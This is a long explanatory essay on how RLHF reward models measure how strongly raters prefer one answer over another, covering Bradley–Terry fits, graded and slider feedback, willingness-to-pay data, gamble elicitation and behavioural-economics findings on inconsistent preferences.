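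A reward model can fit raters' choices perfectly and still miss how much more one improvement is worth than another. Zhao and colleagues consider raters who choose each answer in proportion to its value. Suppose the two answers to one prompt are worth 0.2 and 0.1, and the two answers to another are worth 0.8 and 0.4. Raters choose the better answer two thirds of the time on both prompts, and the usual formula fits these choices perfectly with a difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, each time. But the improvement on the second prompt is worth four times as much. They prove that comparisons from such raters can lead to a model even further from the best than their result for noiseless raters guarantees, partly because the proof for these proportional raters allows some prompts to matter much more than others.

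The developers therefore need to know the right curve in advance. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* proves that if they don't, the best policy can be impossible to determine even when there are only two candidates. In practice, the curve matters more when the choices are more lopsided. Replacing Bradley–Terry's logistic noise with bell-curve noise lowers the ratio between the dangerous advice and the small fix only from 1.95 to 1.75. If raters avoided the dangerous advice 99.99% of the time, the same replacement would lower the ratio from 4.6 to 3.2. The choice of curve makes the most difference for severe harms, where there are very few dissenting choices to check it against.

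Better psychology could improve the curve, but it probably can't remove the problem. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) discuss the related task of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. They argue that no simple model fully captures how people's choices relate to their preferences, and cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. They also cite proofs that learning the reward and the model of behaviour together from the same data always allows degenerate solutions. In RLHF, a choice rate pooled over many raters also mixes individual raters' hesitation with disagreement between them.

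*GOPO* (2026) avoids relying on the distances between rewards by training the policy on the ranks of sampled answers. This protects training from distances that are wrong, but the ranks of answers to one prompt don't show how much that prompt matters. The algorithm then determines how much a gain on one prompt counts against a loss on another.

### One label for each pair

Measuring strength of preference this way also requires choice rates, which developers rarely have. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain one comparison for each pair of answers. A single choice of A over B is consistent with A being chosen 55% of the time or 99.9% of the time.

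Repeating comparisons is expensive and works worst for the differences that matter most. If raters choose another answer over a dangerous one 98% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that they would do so in every one of 50 comparisons. The best-fitting reward difference would then be infinite.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to one label per pair could also, in theory, push the reward differences towards infinity, because a larger difference always fits the one observed choice better. Reward models still produce finite scores, partly because a neural network gives similar scores to similar answers. Other raters' choices on thousands of similar pairs, some of them opposite, therefore limit the reward difference for any one pair.

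Most of the distance information in a real reward model therefore comes from this pooling. Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations suggest that pooling recovers a fair amount. They created artificial items with known utilities, trained small networks on up to 50 comparisons between them, and measured the correlation between the true and learned sizes of the utility differences. With 50 comparisons and simulated raters who never made mistakes, the Bradley–Terry model reached a correlation of 0.53. Since there were no mistakes whose frequency could indicate distance, the network must have learned distances by generalising from one comparison to another. But the correlation is an average over ordinary differences between random items, so it doesn't show whether a model would get the size of a rare and extreme harm right.

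### What comparisons can measure

The best argument for using comparisons to measure strength of preference comes from pairs that trade one attribute against another. Suppose one answer to a cooking question contains a minor error, and the other has no error but fewer useful details. If raters split evenly when the difference is three details, a minor error offsets three details. An even split means equal reward under Bradley–Terry and under any other noise curve that treats the two answers symmetrically. This estimate of the trade-off therefore doesn't depend on how the consistency of raters' choices relates to the strength of their preferences.

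A reward model can apply a trade-off from one prompt to another. Suppose raters split evenly between a recipe with one minor error and an error-free recipe with three fewer details. Suppose that in health questions they also split evenly between an answer with slightly risky advice and a safe answer with 30 fewer details. If a detail is worth the same in cooking and in health, the risky advice lowers the score as much as ten minor errors in a recipe, though no rater compared the two.

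This is consistent with Whitfill and Slocum's theorem because the theorem allows a developer to value every prompt separately. Under that assumption, a detail in a health answer could be worth a hundred details in a recipe, and nothing in the data would rule it out. A reward model rules it out by using the same features for many prompts. The disagreement is therefore about whether similar features have similar value across prompts. That seems plausible for two recipes, but much less so for a recipe and a question about an overdose. Kaufmann and colleagues make a similar point about datasets that compare poems only with poems and code only with code, which provide no basis for comparing a poem with code.

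Pooling also requires attributes to vary independently. If more accurate answers in the data are always longer to the same degree, a reward model that gives 2 points for accuracy and none for length predicts the same choices as one that gives 2 points for length and none for accuracy. Their scores differ in training once the policy starts writing longer answers that are no more accurate. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show which model is right, but pairs that differ in only one of the two attributes would.

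Unequal noise distorts the rates too. If the noise in judging some attribute is s times as large as the model assumes, the learned reward difference is the true difference divided by s. Raters without medical training may spot a clumsy sentence easily but struggle to tell a safe dose from an unsafe one. If their judgements of doses are five times as noisy, a dosage error gets a fifth of the weight it should have relative to a clumsy sentence, even if the raters care far more about the dose.

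Ordinary pairs of answers cannot measure some exchange rates. If raters reject an answer that explains how to make a poison no matter how many useful details it includes, then no number of details will split their choices evenly. Their choices show only that the harm outweighs the largest number of details tried, not by how much.

### Separate labels for help and harm

To teach an assistant how to trade help against harm, developers most need pairs in which one answer is more helpful and the other less harmful, but a common way of collecting data leaves these pairs out. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the procedure behind an influential dataset. Workers chose the more helpful of two answers for some prompts. For others, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and labelled the answers by harmfulness, so they never had to decide how much harm a given amount of help would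 justify.

Some developers train two models. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), for example, fits a reward model to helpfulness and a separate cost model to harmfulness. A difference of 2 in the reward score reflects how consistently people agree about which answer is more helpful, while the same difference in the cost score reflects how clear the labels were about harm. Doubling every cost score would not change which of two answers is rated more harmful, but it would halve the amount of harm that one unit of helpfulness could offset. Since no comparison in the data relates the two scales, someone has to choose the conversion rate on other grounds.

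Training one model on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels puts them on one scale, but raters still haven't judged how much of one is worth how much of the other. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports training models on 42,000 comparisons each, with the share of helpfulness data ranging from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained on only one kind of label did significantly worse than chance on the other, probably because a refusal often wins when raters look for the less harmful answer and loses when they look for the more helpful one.

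Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture, possibly because they are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, the researchers suggest. Such a model can learn which standard to apply to which prompt, but that doesn't teach it what to do when the standards conflict, as they do for a request that is both reasonable and risky, such as a question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trained 54 reward models on the split dataset, partly because its explicit division allows comparison between models trained on one objective and models trained on both.

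Little information may be missing. If the scales for help and harm are each sound, a single number converts one into the other, and raters could supply it by comparing answers that differ in both. For the wider problem of trade-offs between prompts, Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory. With m strategies, a number of cardinal judgements proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep the shortfall from the best model within a constant factor, instead of letting it grow with m. A cardinal judgement could be a flag on an especially bad answer or a statement of how much better one answer is than another. The result assumes that these judgements are accurate, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to collect accurate ones.

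## Asking people how much better one answer is

People compare answers easily but aren't used to putting a number on the difference. Developers have asked them for grades, slider positions, sums of money and choices between gambles. Each method needs a different assumption to turn the replies into a distance between two rewards.

### Slightly better or much better

The cheapest method is to ask raters how much better one answer is when they compare two. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets, raters score one answer against the other on a seven-point scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The grades are ordered, but they don't show whether "significantly better" is worth twice or ten times as much as "slightly better".

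Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to fill this gap. In all three, the developer picks the numbers:

- **Margins:** subtract 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the reward difference, depending on the grade, before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. A "significantly better" answer then has to lead by 3 points more than a "negligibly better" one to fit equally well.
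- **Scaling:** multiply a comparison's training loss by 3, 2 or 1, so that a strong preference counts as much as three weak ones.
- **Soft labels:** treat the grade as a choice rate, such as 95%, 85%, 75% or 65%.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 95% choice rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.9, and a 65% rate to about 0.6. The reward difference for "significantly better" is therefore nearly five times that for "negligibly better", but only because somebody assigned those percentages to the two labels.

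Afsharrad and colleagues instead treat the grades as ordered categories, as statisticians do with survey answers. Their model adds logistic noise to the difference between the two answers' rewards, then uses cut-offs to convert the result into a grade. Suppose the cut-offs are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and one answer's reward is 2 points higher. The model gives "significantly better" a probability of about 27%, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20%, "about equal" 11% and a grade in favour of the other answer 8%. Training adjusts the rewards and the cut-offs together to make the raters' actual grades as probable as possible.

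This removes the hand-picked numbers, but the distances still depend on the shape of the noise, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. The method also assumes that the cut-offs between grades are the same for every prompt. If they are, a rater who calls one bug fix "significantly better" and one poem "slightly better" has indirectly compared the two prompts, which raters never do when they only choose the better answer. The comparison is lost if raters judge poems and code by different standards. The top grade also has no upper limit, so a rater may give it both to a complete answer over a useless one and to a safe dose over a fatal one.

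The grades also don't always determine the scale of the rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every reward difference already falls between the right cut-offs, multiplying all the rewards and cut-offs by the same number above 1 improves the fit. They add a penalty on large cut-offs to stop the numbers from growing without limit.

They trained reward models from three language models on both datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, which gives 12 average scores. The ordered-category model with symmetric cut-offs had the highest average in seven cases, and one of the older methods won in four. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The older methods managed at most 16.1% and 48.7% when the researchers fitted cut-offs to them afterwards. (The paper also gives figures of about 55% and 85%, but for validation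 data.)

The model's ranking errors, measured in points of reward, were on average 87% smaller than those of a plain Bradley–Terry model. This result is harder to interpret because some of the drop may come from the penalty on cut-offs, which can shrink every reward difference, including the correct ones. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, fell by 35%.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether reward models improve when raters also state how strong their preference is. In the dataset they used, four raters judged each pair of answers and called their preference "slight" or "clear". Their method, ResponseRank, trains the reward model to give a rater's clear preferences larger reward differences than the same rater's slight ones. This raised the score on a benchmark for reward models by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, which could easily be chance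 (p = 0.414). When the method instead ranked pairs by how many of the four raters agreed, the gain was 3.0 points. Agreement was the better signal in this test, although raters can also all agree about a trivial difference.

### Comparing two preferences

Raters who struggle to grade the strength of a preference may find it easier to compare two preferences. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking them which of the two is stronger. If a rater prefers A to B and C to D, and the first preference is stronger, then r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D). The two pairs can come from different prompts, so a rater could judge whether getting the better of two bug fixes matters more than getting the better of two poems. In training, the weaker pair's current reward difference becomes the margin that the stronger pair's difference has to exceed.

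One such judgement only shows which of two differences is larger. To establish that dangerous advice matters 20 times as much as a repeated sentence, raters would need something like a series of answers, each better than the last by one small fix, with every fix equally valuable. They would then have to judge that the dangerous advice outweighs 19 of these fixes together but not 21.

Chittepu and colleagues used labels from AI systems instead of people. In one experiment, they took 5,000 preferences and asked the language model GPT-4.1-mini which were stronger. A separate reward model scored the resulting system's answers higher than those of ordinary DPO 62% of the time, compared with 57% for a system trained with numerical scores as margins. But the reward differences it learned were only weakly correlated with the differences in the dataset's scores (0.14, compared with 0.12 for ordinary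 DPO). The method can improve answers without accurately measuring how much better one answer is than another, and it still needs to be tested with human raters.

### Sliders

People can report the size of a preference directly with a slider. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) use one to teach a robot how to serve a drink. The user watches two possible paths and moves the slider towards the better one. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference.

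Wilde and colleagues assume that the slider's position is proportional to the reward difference, apart from random noise, until it reaches the end. If a user reaches the end at a difference of 7 points, a position of 0.5 means a difference of 3.5 points. A plain choice would show only that the difference is above zero. The researchers prove that, for users who make no errors, the worst-case mistake in the learned reward is never larger with a slider than with choices. They also report two user studies with a real robot, which suggest that sliders work better in practice.

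The ends of the slider limit what it can measure. A user who pushes it all the way for a path that spills the drink can't push it further for a path that knocks a hot pan off the stove. The robot had a single task, so one scale could cover all its paths. Raters of chatbot answers would have to use the same scale for a birthday poem and a question about an overdose. If they adjusted the scale to fit each prompt, the slider positions would measure how much better one answer to a prompt is than another, but not how that difference compares with a difference on another prompt. That comparison is the information missing in Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem.

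### Willingness to pay

People already use money to compare things that have little in common, and a price has no fixed upper limit. Whitfill and Slocum therefore ask raters for their willingness to pay, which is the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one.

If w is the stated payment for moving from answer y to answer y′, the reward model is trained to minimise the squared error:

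(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

Suppose a rater would pay $2 to remove a piece of dangerous advice and $0.10 to remove a repeated sentence. The target reward differences are 2 and 0.1, so the dangerous advice counts 20 times as much as the repetition, no matter how consistently raters choose either improvement. Whitfill and Slocum also use a version without a separate reward model, called cardinal DPO. It replaces r(y) with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training.

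They prove that with enough of these payments, the model with the highest average reward is always the best one available. The proof assumes that value is linear in money, so $5 has to be worth exactly five times as much as $1.

Their public dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains payments for over 25,000 pairs of answers. Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, stated the payments and earned about $15 an hour. They reported that stating a payment took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. Each pair in the training data has a payment from one rater, and on a small separate set the raters agreed with each other about 67% of the time. Some of the numbers are instead values relative to a reference improvement set to 1, because the researchers also tried asking for values that way.

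The individual labels look reasonable. One rater gave 6.34 for replacing "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error, with a proper list of data structures, and 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the phrase "nuclear family". On held-out pairs, a model trained on payments predicted the payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, so the payments aren't pure noise.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution isn't logistic. This argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise within each comparison but doesn't restrict how the true differences vary between pairs.

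### Does training on payments help?

Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for raters to compare the models as a whole. The raters also chose between the answers to each prompt and stated a payment. The researchers then trained on these labels to see which model each method would favour. Across 401 cases, cardinal DPO favoured the model the rater preferred 90.3% of the time, and ordinary DPO did so 83.3% of the time. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. These add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when a rater was indifferent, which implies 12 ties.

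This is good evidence that payments for separate answers add up to something close to a rater's overall preference. It doesn't show that the payments are accurate in any wider sense, because the same people provided both the payments and the overall preferences. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results, which may have exaggerated the gap.

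The second experiment used an existing reward model as the ground truth and labelled each pair of answers with the exact difference in their rewards. Cardinal DPO reached an average reward about 50% higher than ordinary DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Human raters can't supply exact differences, so the benefit with human labels is probably smaller.

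The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on CardinalPrefs. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each improvement was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
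| Preferred answer, substantive improvements | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred answer, improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The cardinal method lost 11 points on style and gained 2 to 4 points where the payment or the importance was higher. It was designed to make this trade-off, but the gains are small. Guessing would pick the preferred answer about half the time, so neither method learned the raters' ordinary choices well. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the cardinal method beat GPT-4 about 55% more often than ordinary DPO did, but still on only 6% of the prompts. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely differed between the methods.

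The results also depend heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table uses β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, cardinal DPO produced the preferred answer 65% of the time and ordinary DPO 50%. At β = 0.25, both produced it 34% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for the third experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the methods is noise.

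No rater paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a review which, on their reading, found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. Overstating every payment by the same factor wouldn't change the exchange rates, but they would change if raters overstated payments for some kinds of improvement more than others. For example, a rater who wants to look responsible might name a high price for removing dangerous advice, knowing they won't have to pay it.

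Linearity in money is plausible for sums of a few dollars but much less so for severe harms, where the amount depends on what the rater can afford. Raters also state what an answer is worth to them, but instructions for making a poison mostly harm other people. A rater might pay very little to avoid receiving such instructions and still think the assistant should never provide them.

An independent replication doesn't seem to have appeared yet, and it would be worth running one with larger models and several raters per pair.

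### Choices between a sure thing and a gamble

Gambles like the one between holidays in Cardiff and Amsterdam measure preferences in the units that reinforcement learning needs. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes the usual version, the standard gamble, in which the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. The utility of the certain outcome then equals the indifference point p.

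For an assistant, the certain outcome might be a refusal, and the gamble a useful answer with probability p and a harmful one otherwise. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (2012) offers a more natural reading for software than a lottery over a single answer, in which p is the share of occasions when the program behaves in the best way. To check the original scores of +1, 0 and −20, which break even at 95.2%, a rater could compare a thousand refusals with a thousand conversations containing 952 useful answers and 48 harmful ones.

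The same paper notes that people can hardly state p with confidence but find yes-or-no questions about a particular gamble easier. Each reply can halve the remaining range, so seven replies locate p to within 0.01. This is too coarse to distinguish between serious harms. If one harm is 5,000 times as bad as a useful answer is good and another is 10,000 times as bad, their indifference points are 0.9998 and 0.9999.

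It helps to vary the chance of failure by multiplying it instead of adding equal steps. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) offers people gambles on their life satisfaction in which failure means death, with risks from one in two down to one in a million. The researchers place each person's indifference point midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the highest risk the person accepts and the lowest the person rejects. They also turn the choices into a training target with a formula like Bradley–Terry, using the gamble's average utility in place of an answer's reward.

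Gambles yield correct distances only if people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) points out that people overweight rare catastrophes, and that an algorithm that ignores this may learn a biased reward. Suppose a rater is indifferent between a refusal and a gamble with a one-in-1,000 chance of harm, but treats that chance as one in 100. If a useful answer scores +1 and a refusal scores 0, the algorithm infers a score of −999 for the harm, although the rater's real score is −99. The paper proposes a model of how people distort probabilities but does not test it on people. The researchers in the life-satisfaction study found no empirical tests of the usual distortion formulas for probabilities below 1%, a range that includes many of the gambles that matter for an assistant.

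Gambles can also test the assumption behind payments, which is that people value money linearly. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) asked 15 people standard gamble questions about money. A typical question was what chance of winning €5,000, or else nothing, would be as good as a certain €30. A rater who values money linearly and weighs probabilities at face value would answer 0.6%, so a very different answer means that at least one of those conditions doesn't hold.

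Gambles between answers to one prompt wouldn't show how to convert values on that prompt to values on another, so people have to evaluate mixtures that affect many prompts at once. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) considers a developer who sends each conversation to a randomly chosen version of a system, where some versions refuse more harmless requests and others give more harmful replies. Stakeholders only accept or reject a proposed mixture of versions. The paper assumes that a flat boundary separates the mixtures a person accepts from those they reject. With enough different versions, the slope of that boundary would show how many extra refusals the person would tolerate to avoid one harmful reply.

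### Anchoring the scale

The zero and unit of a grade or slider scale have no meaning outside the dataset. Health researchers had a similar problem in the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease. They needed a disability weight for every condition, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

For the study's 2010 edition, researchers described two people with different conditions and asked respondents which was healthier. Many such choices placed the conditions on a relative scale, but didn't establish how close the worst condition came to death. So the researchers also asked some respondents to compare two health programmes, one that prevented a number of deaths and one that prevented a larger number of cases of a lasting but non-fatal condition. If someone considers preventing 4,000 cases as good as preventing 1,000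 deaths, each case counts a quarter as much as a death, and the condition's weight is 0.25. The researchers used the conditions that appeared in both kinds of question to convert the relative scale into weights for all the others.

AI answers would need at least two anchors that mean the same thing on every prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if the reward of one reference answer is known, the choice data determine a unique reward function. But one known reward sets only the constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the best policy. The unit of reward would still come from the noise in raters' choices.

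Whitfill and Slocum try to set a unit by defining a reference improvement as worth 1. It can work as an anchor only if every rater sees the same improvement and values it equally. Refusal is a poor choice for the other anchor because how bad it is varies so much between prompts. The anchors could instead be consequences, such as an hour saved for a user and a death. Raters would also have to compare some intermediate outcomes with both anchors, so that developers could check that the scale stays consistent between small benefits and severe harms.

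Even then, researchers would have to connect answers to consequences. Death is equally bad whichever disease causes it, but the harm from a paragraph about poisons depends on who reads it and what they do next. Suppose people judge a death to be as bad as losing 2 million hours, and an answer leads to one death for every 100,000 people who receive it. The expected harm is then equivalent to 20 lost hours per reader, so the answer would have to save each reader more than 20 hours on average to be worth giving. Raters could supply the 2 million hours, which is a value judgement, but asking about their preferences wouldn't reveal how often the answer leads to a death, which is a factual estimate.

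## Whether people's trade-offs are consistent

Grades, payments and gambles are all ways to measure a number that the rater is assumed to have already. Psychologists have tested that assumption for more than fifty years, mostly with bets and consumer goods, and have found that the number often depends on how they ask for it.

### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. Both bets in a pair had about the same expected value, but one offered a high chance of a modest win and the other a lower chance of a large one. For example:

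- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (worth $3.95 on average)
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (worth $3.94 on average)

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, happened only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed on every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

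The effect was smaller but still appeared when 14 students played for real money. Each student made every decision three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the final one, but they still priced the riskier bet higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. People chose the safer bet more often when the riskier bet could lose more compared with it (correlation 0.82), but the difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The relative size of the prizes affected prices but not choices.

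This is a problem for anyone setting a penalty, because a penalty is meant to represent a possible loss. If raters of chatbot answers behave like these students, a developer who trains on their stated prices will get a smaller penalty for the same harm than one who trains on their choices. Whether raters do behave this way is an open question, because an answer to a medical question doesn't come with a stated prize and probability.

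### Choosing and matching

Another way to measure a trade-off is matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) compared matching with choice. In one problem, about 600 people die on Israel's roads each year. One safety programme would reduce this to 500 for $55 million, and another would reduce it to 570 for $12 million.

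About two thirds of the people who chose between the programmes picked the more expensive one. It saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, so their choice implies that a life is worth at least $614,000. Other people saw the same problem with one of the costs or death tolls missing and filled in the number. Their answers nearly always implied a lower value for a life, at which the cheaper programme would be better.

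People therefore gave more weight to the more important attribute, lives, when they chose than when they matched. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the comparison to other kinds of question. People favoured the more important attribute when they judged how strongly they preferred an option, as they did when choosing. They favoured it less when they put a money value on the options, as they did when matching, and rating scales came in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that this happens because the more important attribute gets more weight when people are telling options apart than when they are making them equal.

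If raters think of safety as the main attribute of an answer, this ordering predicts a larger penalty for harm from grades such as "significantly better" than from willingness to pay. It also makes the even split harder to interpret, though that looked like the most trustworthy way to infer a trade-off from choices. Raters might split evenly between an answer with a minor error and an error-free answer with three fewer details, but say "two" when asked how many details would make up for the error.

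### Gains and losses

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses count for more. The reference point is often whatever a person has now or expects to get. In 1992 they estimated a formula for this from people's answers about gambles for money. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give it as:

- value of a gain of z: z^0.88
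- value of a loss of z: −2.25 × z^0.88

The figures are medians, and individuals varied. If we ignore any distortion of probabilities, a person with these median values would accept a coin flip that could lose them $100 only if it could win them at least about $251.

This makes the size of a penalty depend on the reference point. Suppose a rater's underlying values are 1 for a useful answer, 0 for a refusal and −10 for a harmful answer, and that losses count double. (The table ignores the exponent.)

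| What the rater takes as normal | Useful answer | Refusal | Harmful answer | Useful answers that offset one harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A refusal | 1 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| A useful answer | 0 | −2 | −22 | 10 |

A rater who expects a refusal sees a useful answer as a gain and a harmful one as a loss. If the rater expects useful answers instead, a refusal also counts as a loss, so the rater needs only half as much usefulness to accept the same amount of harm. The instructions, or the last few examples the rater saw, could be enough to change what the rater expects.

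The reference point that separates gains from losses can't be inferred from people's choices between answers. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't affect those choices, but Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it does change the values people would attach to the answers if the reference point stayed fixed.

### How large is loss aversion?

Researchers still disagree about the factor of 2.25. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. An earlier meta-analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart covered 19 studies and put the average at 1.31. Only six of those studies found significant loss aversion.

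In *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) argue that a popular measure of loss aversion overstates it. Participants see a list of even-chance gambles with the same gain, such as $100, and losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. Someone who rejects every gamble with a loss of $50 or more gets a score of 100/50 = 2. Since no loss on the list is larger than the gain, hardly any pattern of answers can produce a score below 1, and a person who answers at random averages more than 3.

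Mrkva and colleagues reported loss aversion even for losses of a few euros, and a later study began by replicating that result. Only 23% of its 400 online participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing the same small amount. The average loss-aversion score was 1.59 when the losses got steadily larger down the list and 1.32 when the same losses came in random order.

Zeif and Yechiam then changed the list so that the losses ran from $4 to $8 around a gain of $6. In a new group, 51% accepted the even gamble, and the average score was 0.92. Across five studies with 2,001 participants, they found no loss aversion for small amounts, but scores of 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for $100.

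Brown and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well, because few of the study design features they recorded were closely related to the size of the estimate. But comparing whole studies is an imprecise way to detect the effect of a list, and Zeif and Yechiam changed the list directly. Their evidence that format matters seems strong, although the gambles were hypothetical. People may still be strongly loss-averse about large amounts, which are closer to the harms that penalties are supposed to prevent.

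The dispute is informative for developers even though it is unresolved. Shuffling a list changed the measured weight on losses by about a sixth, and changing which losses were on it removed the effect entirely. A developer who asks raters about a series of harms, from mild to severe, should expect similar problems.

### Paying and being paid

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* describes the standard experiment on prices. One person gets a coffee mug and says how much money they would want to give it back. Another person doesn't get a mug and says how much they would pay for one. The first amount, willingness to accept (WTA), is usually much larger than the second, willingness to pay (WTP). The average ratio across published studies ranges from about three to seven, and the gap is wider for public and environmental goods than for ordinary purchases.

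Some of the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would demand to give it up is compatible with stable preferences. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand, and this matters most when nothing else could replace the thing they would lose. It therefore explains the gap well for a forest but poorly for a mug, which is easy to replace.

Whitfill and Slocum asked raters what they would pay to get the better of two answers. They could instead have asked how much compensation raters would want for getting the worse one. Both questions would give the same exchange rates if the compensation were always the same multiple of the payment. But suppose a rater would pay $0.10 to remove a repeated sentence and $2 to remove dangerous advice, and would want $0.15 and $12 to accept them. Dangerous advice would then count 20 times as much as a repeated sentence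 on the first question and 80 times as much on the second.

A developer also could not use a fixed multiplier to convert between the prices at which people would buy and sell something, because one price barely predicts the other. In *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017) asked a representative sample of 3,000 American adults, with real money at stake, for their buying and selling prices for a lottery ticket. The two prices were, if anything, slightly negatively correlated. In published experiments with students, the correlation was about 0.15 to 0.2.

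### What a reward model does with a cycle

A single rater can also be inconsistent without any change in the question. Suppose answer A is the clearest and least accurate of three, C is the most accurate and least clear, and B is in between on both. The rater usually picks the clearer answer when the difference in accuracy is small, and the more accurate one when it's large. They will tend to choose A over B and B over C, but C over A.

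If each of these choices happens 70% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. To see why, note that when every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the fit makes each answer's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. The steps are:

1. A wins 0.7 of its comparisons with B and 0.3 of those with C, for a total of 1. So do B and C in their own comparisons.
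2. Equal rewards predict a 50% chance in every comparison, which also gives each answer a total of 1.
3. The fit is unique apart from an added constant, so no other set of rewards does better.

The rater clearly tended to prefer one answer in each pair, but the reward model predicts that either answer is equally likely to be preferred. It gives all three answers the same score, so training on its scores doesn't favor any of them, and the penalty for drift keeps the policy close to its original mixture of answers.

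A lopsided cycle is worse, because the result looks like an ordinary ranking. If the rater chooses A over B 90% of the time and nothing else changes, the win rates add up to 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. The best fit gives rewards of about 0.27 to A, 0 to C and −0.27 to B. It predicts that the rater will choose A over C 57% of the time, but they actually do so 30% of the time. A policy that maximises this reward writes A, though the rater usually prefers C.

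More data from the same rater wouldn't fix this, since the problem is that three numbers can't represent a cycle. Checking how well the reward model predicts each pair would at least reveal it. (Cycles can also appear when developers pool raters who are each perfectly consistent, which is a separate problem.)

### Separate weights for good and bad examples

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the training method that Ethayarajh and colleagues propose, builds the asymmetry between gains and losses into training. It needs no pairs. Each answer has a label, desirable or undesirable, and training maximises the average of these values:

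- desirable answer: λ_D × σ(β(r − z))
- undesirable answer: λ_U × σ(β(z − r))

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since the start of training, and z is the reference point, an estimate of the policy's average drift. The S-shaped function σ rises from 0 to 1, and β controls how quickly it levels off. Training raises r for desirable answers and lowers it for undesirable ones. The weights λ_D and λ_U scale the effect of each desirable and undesirable example, respectively.

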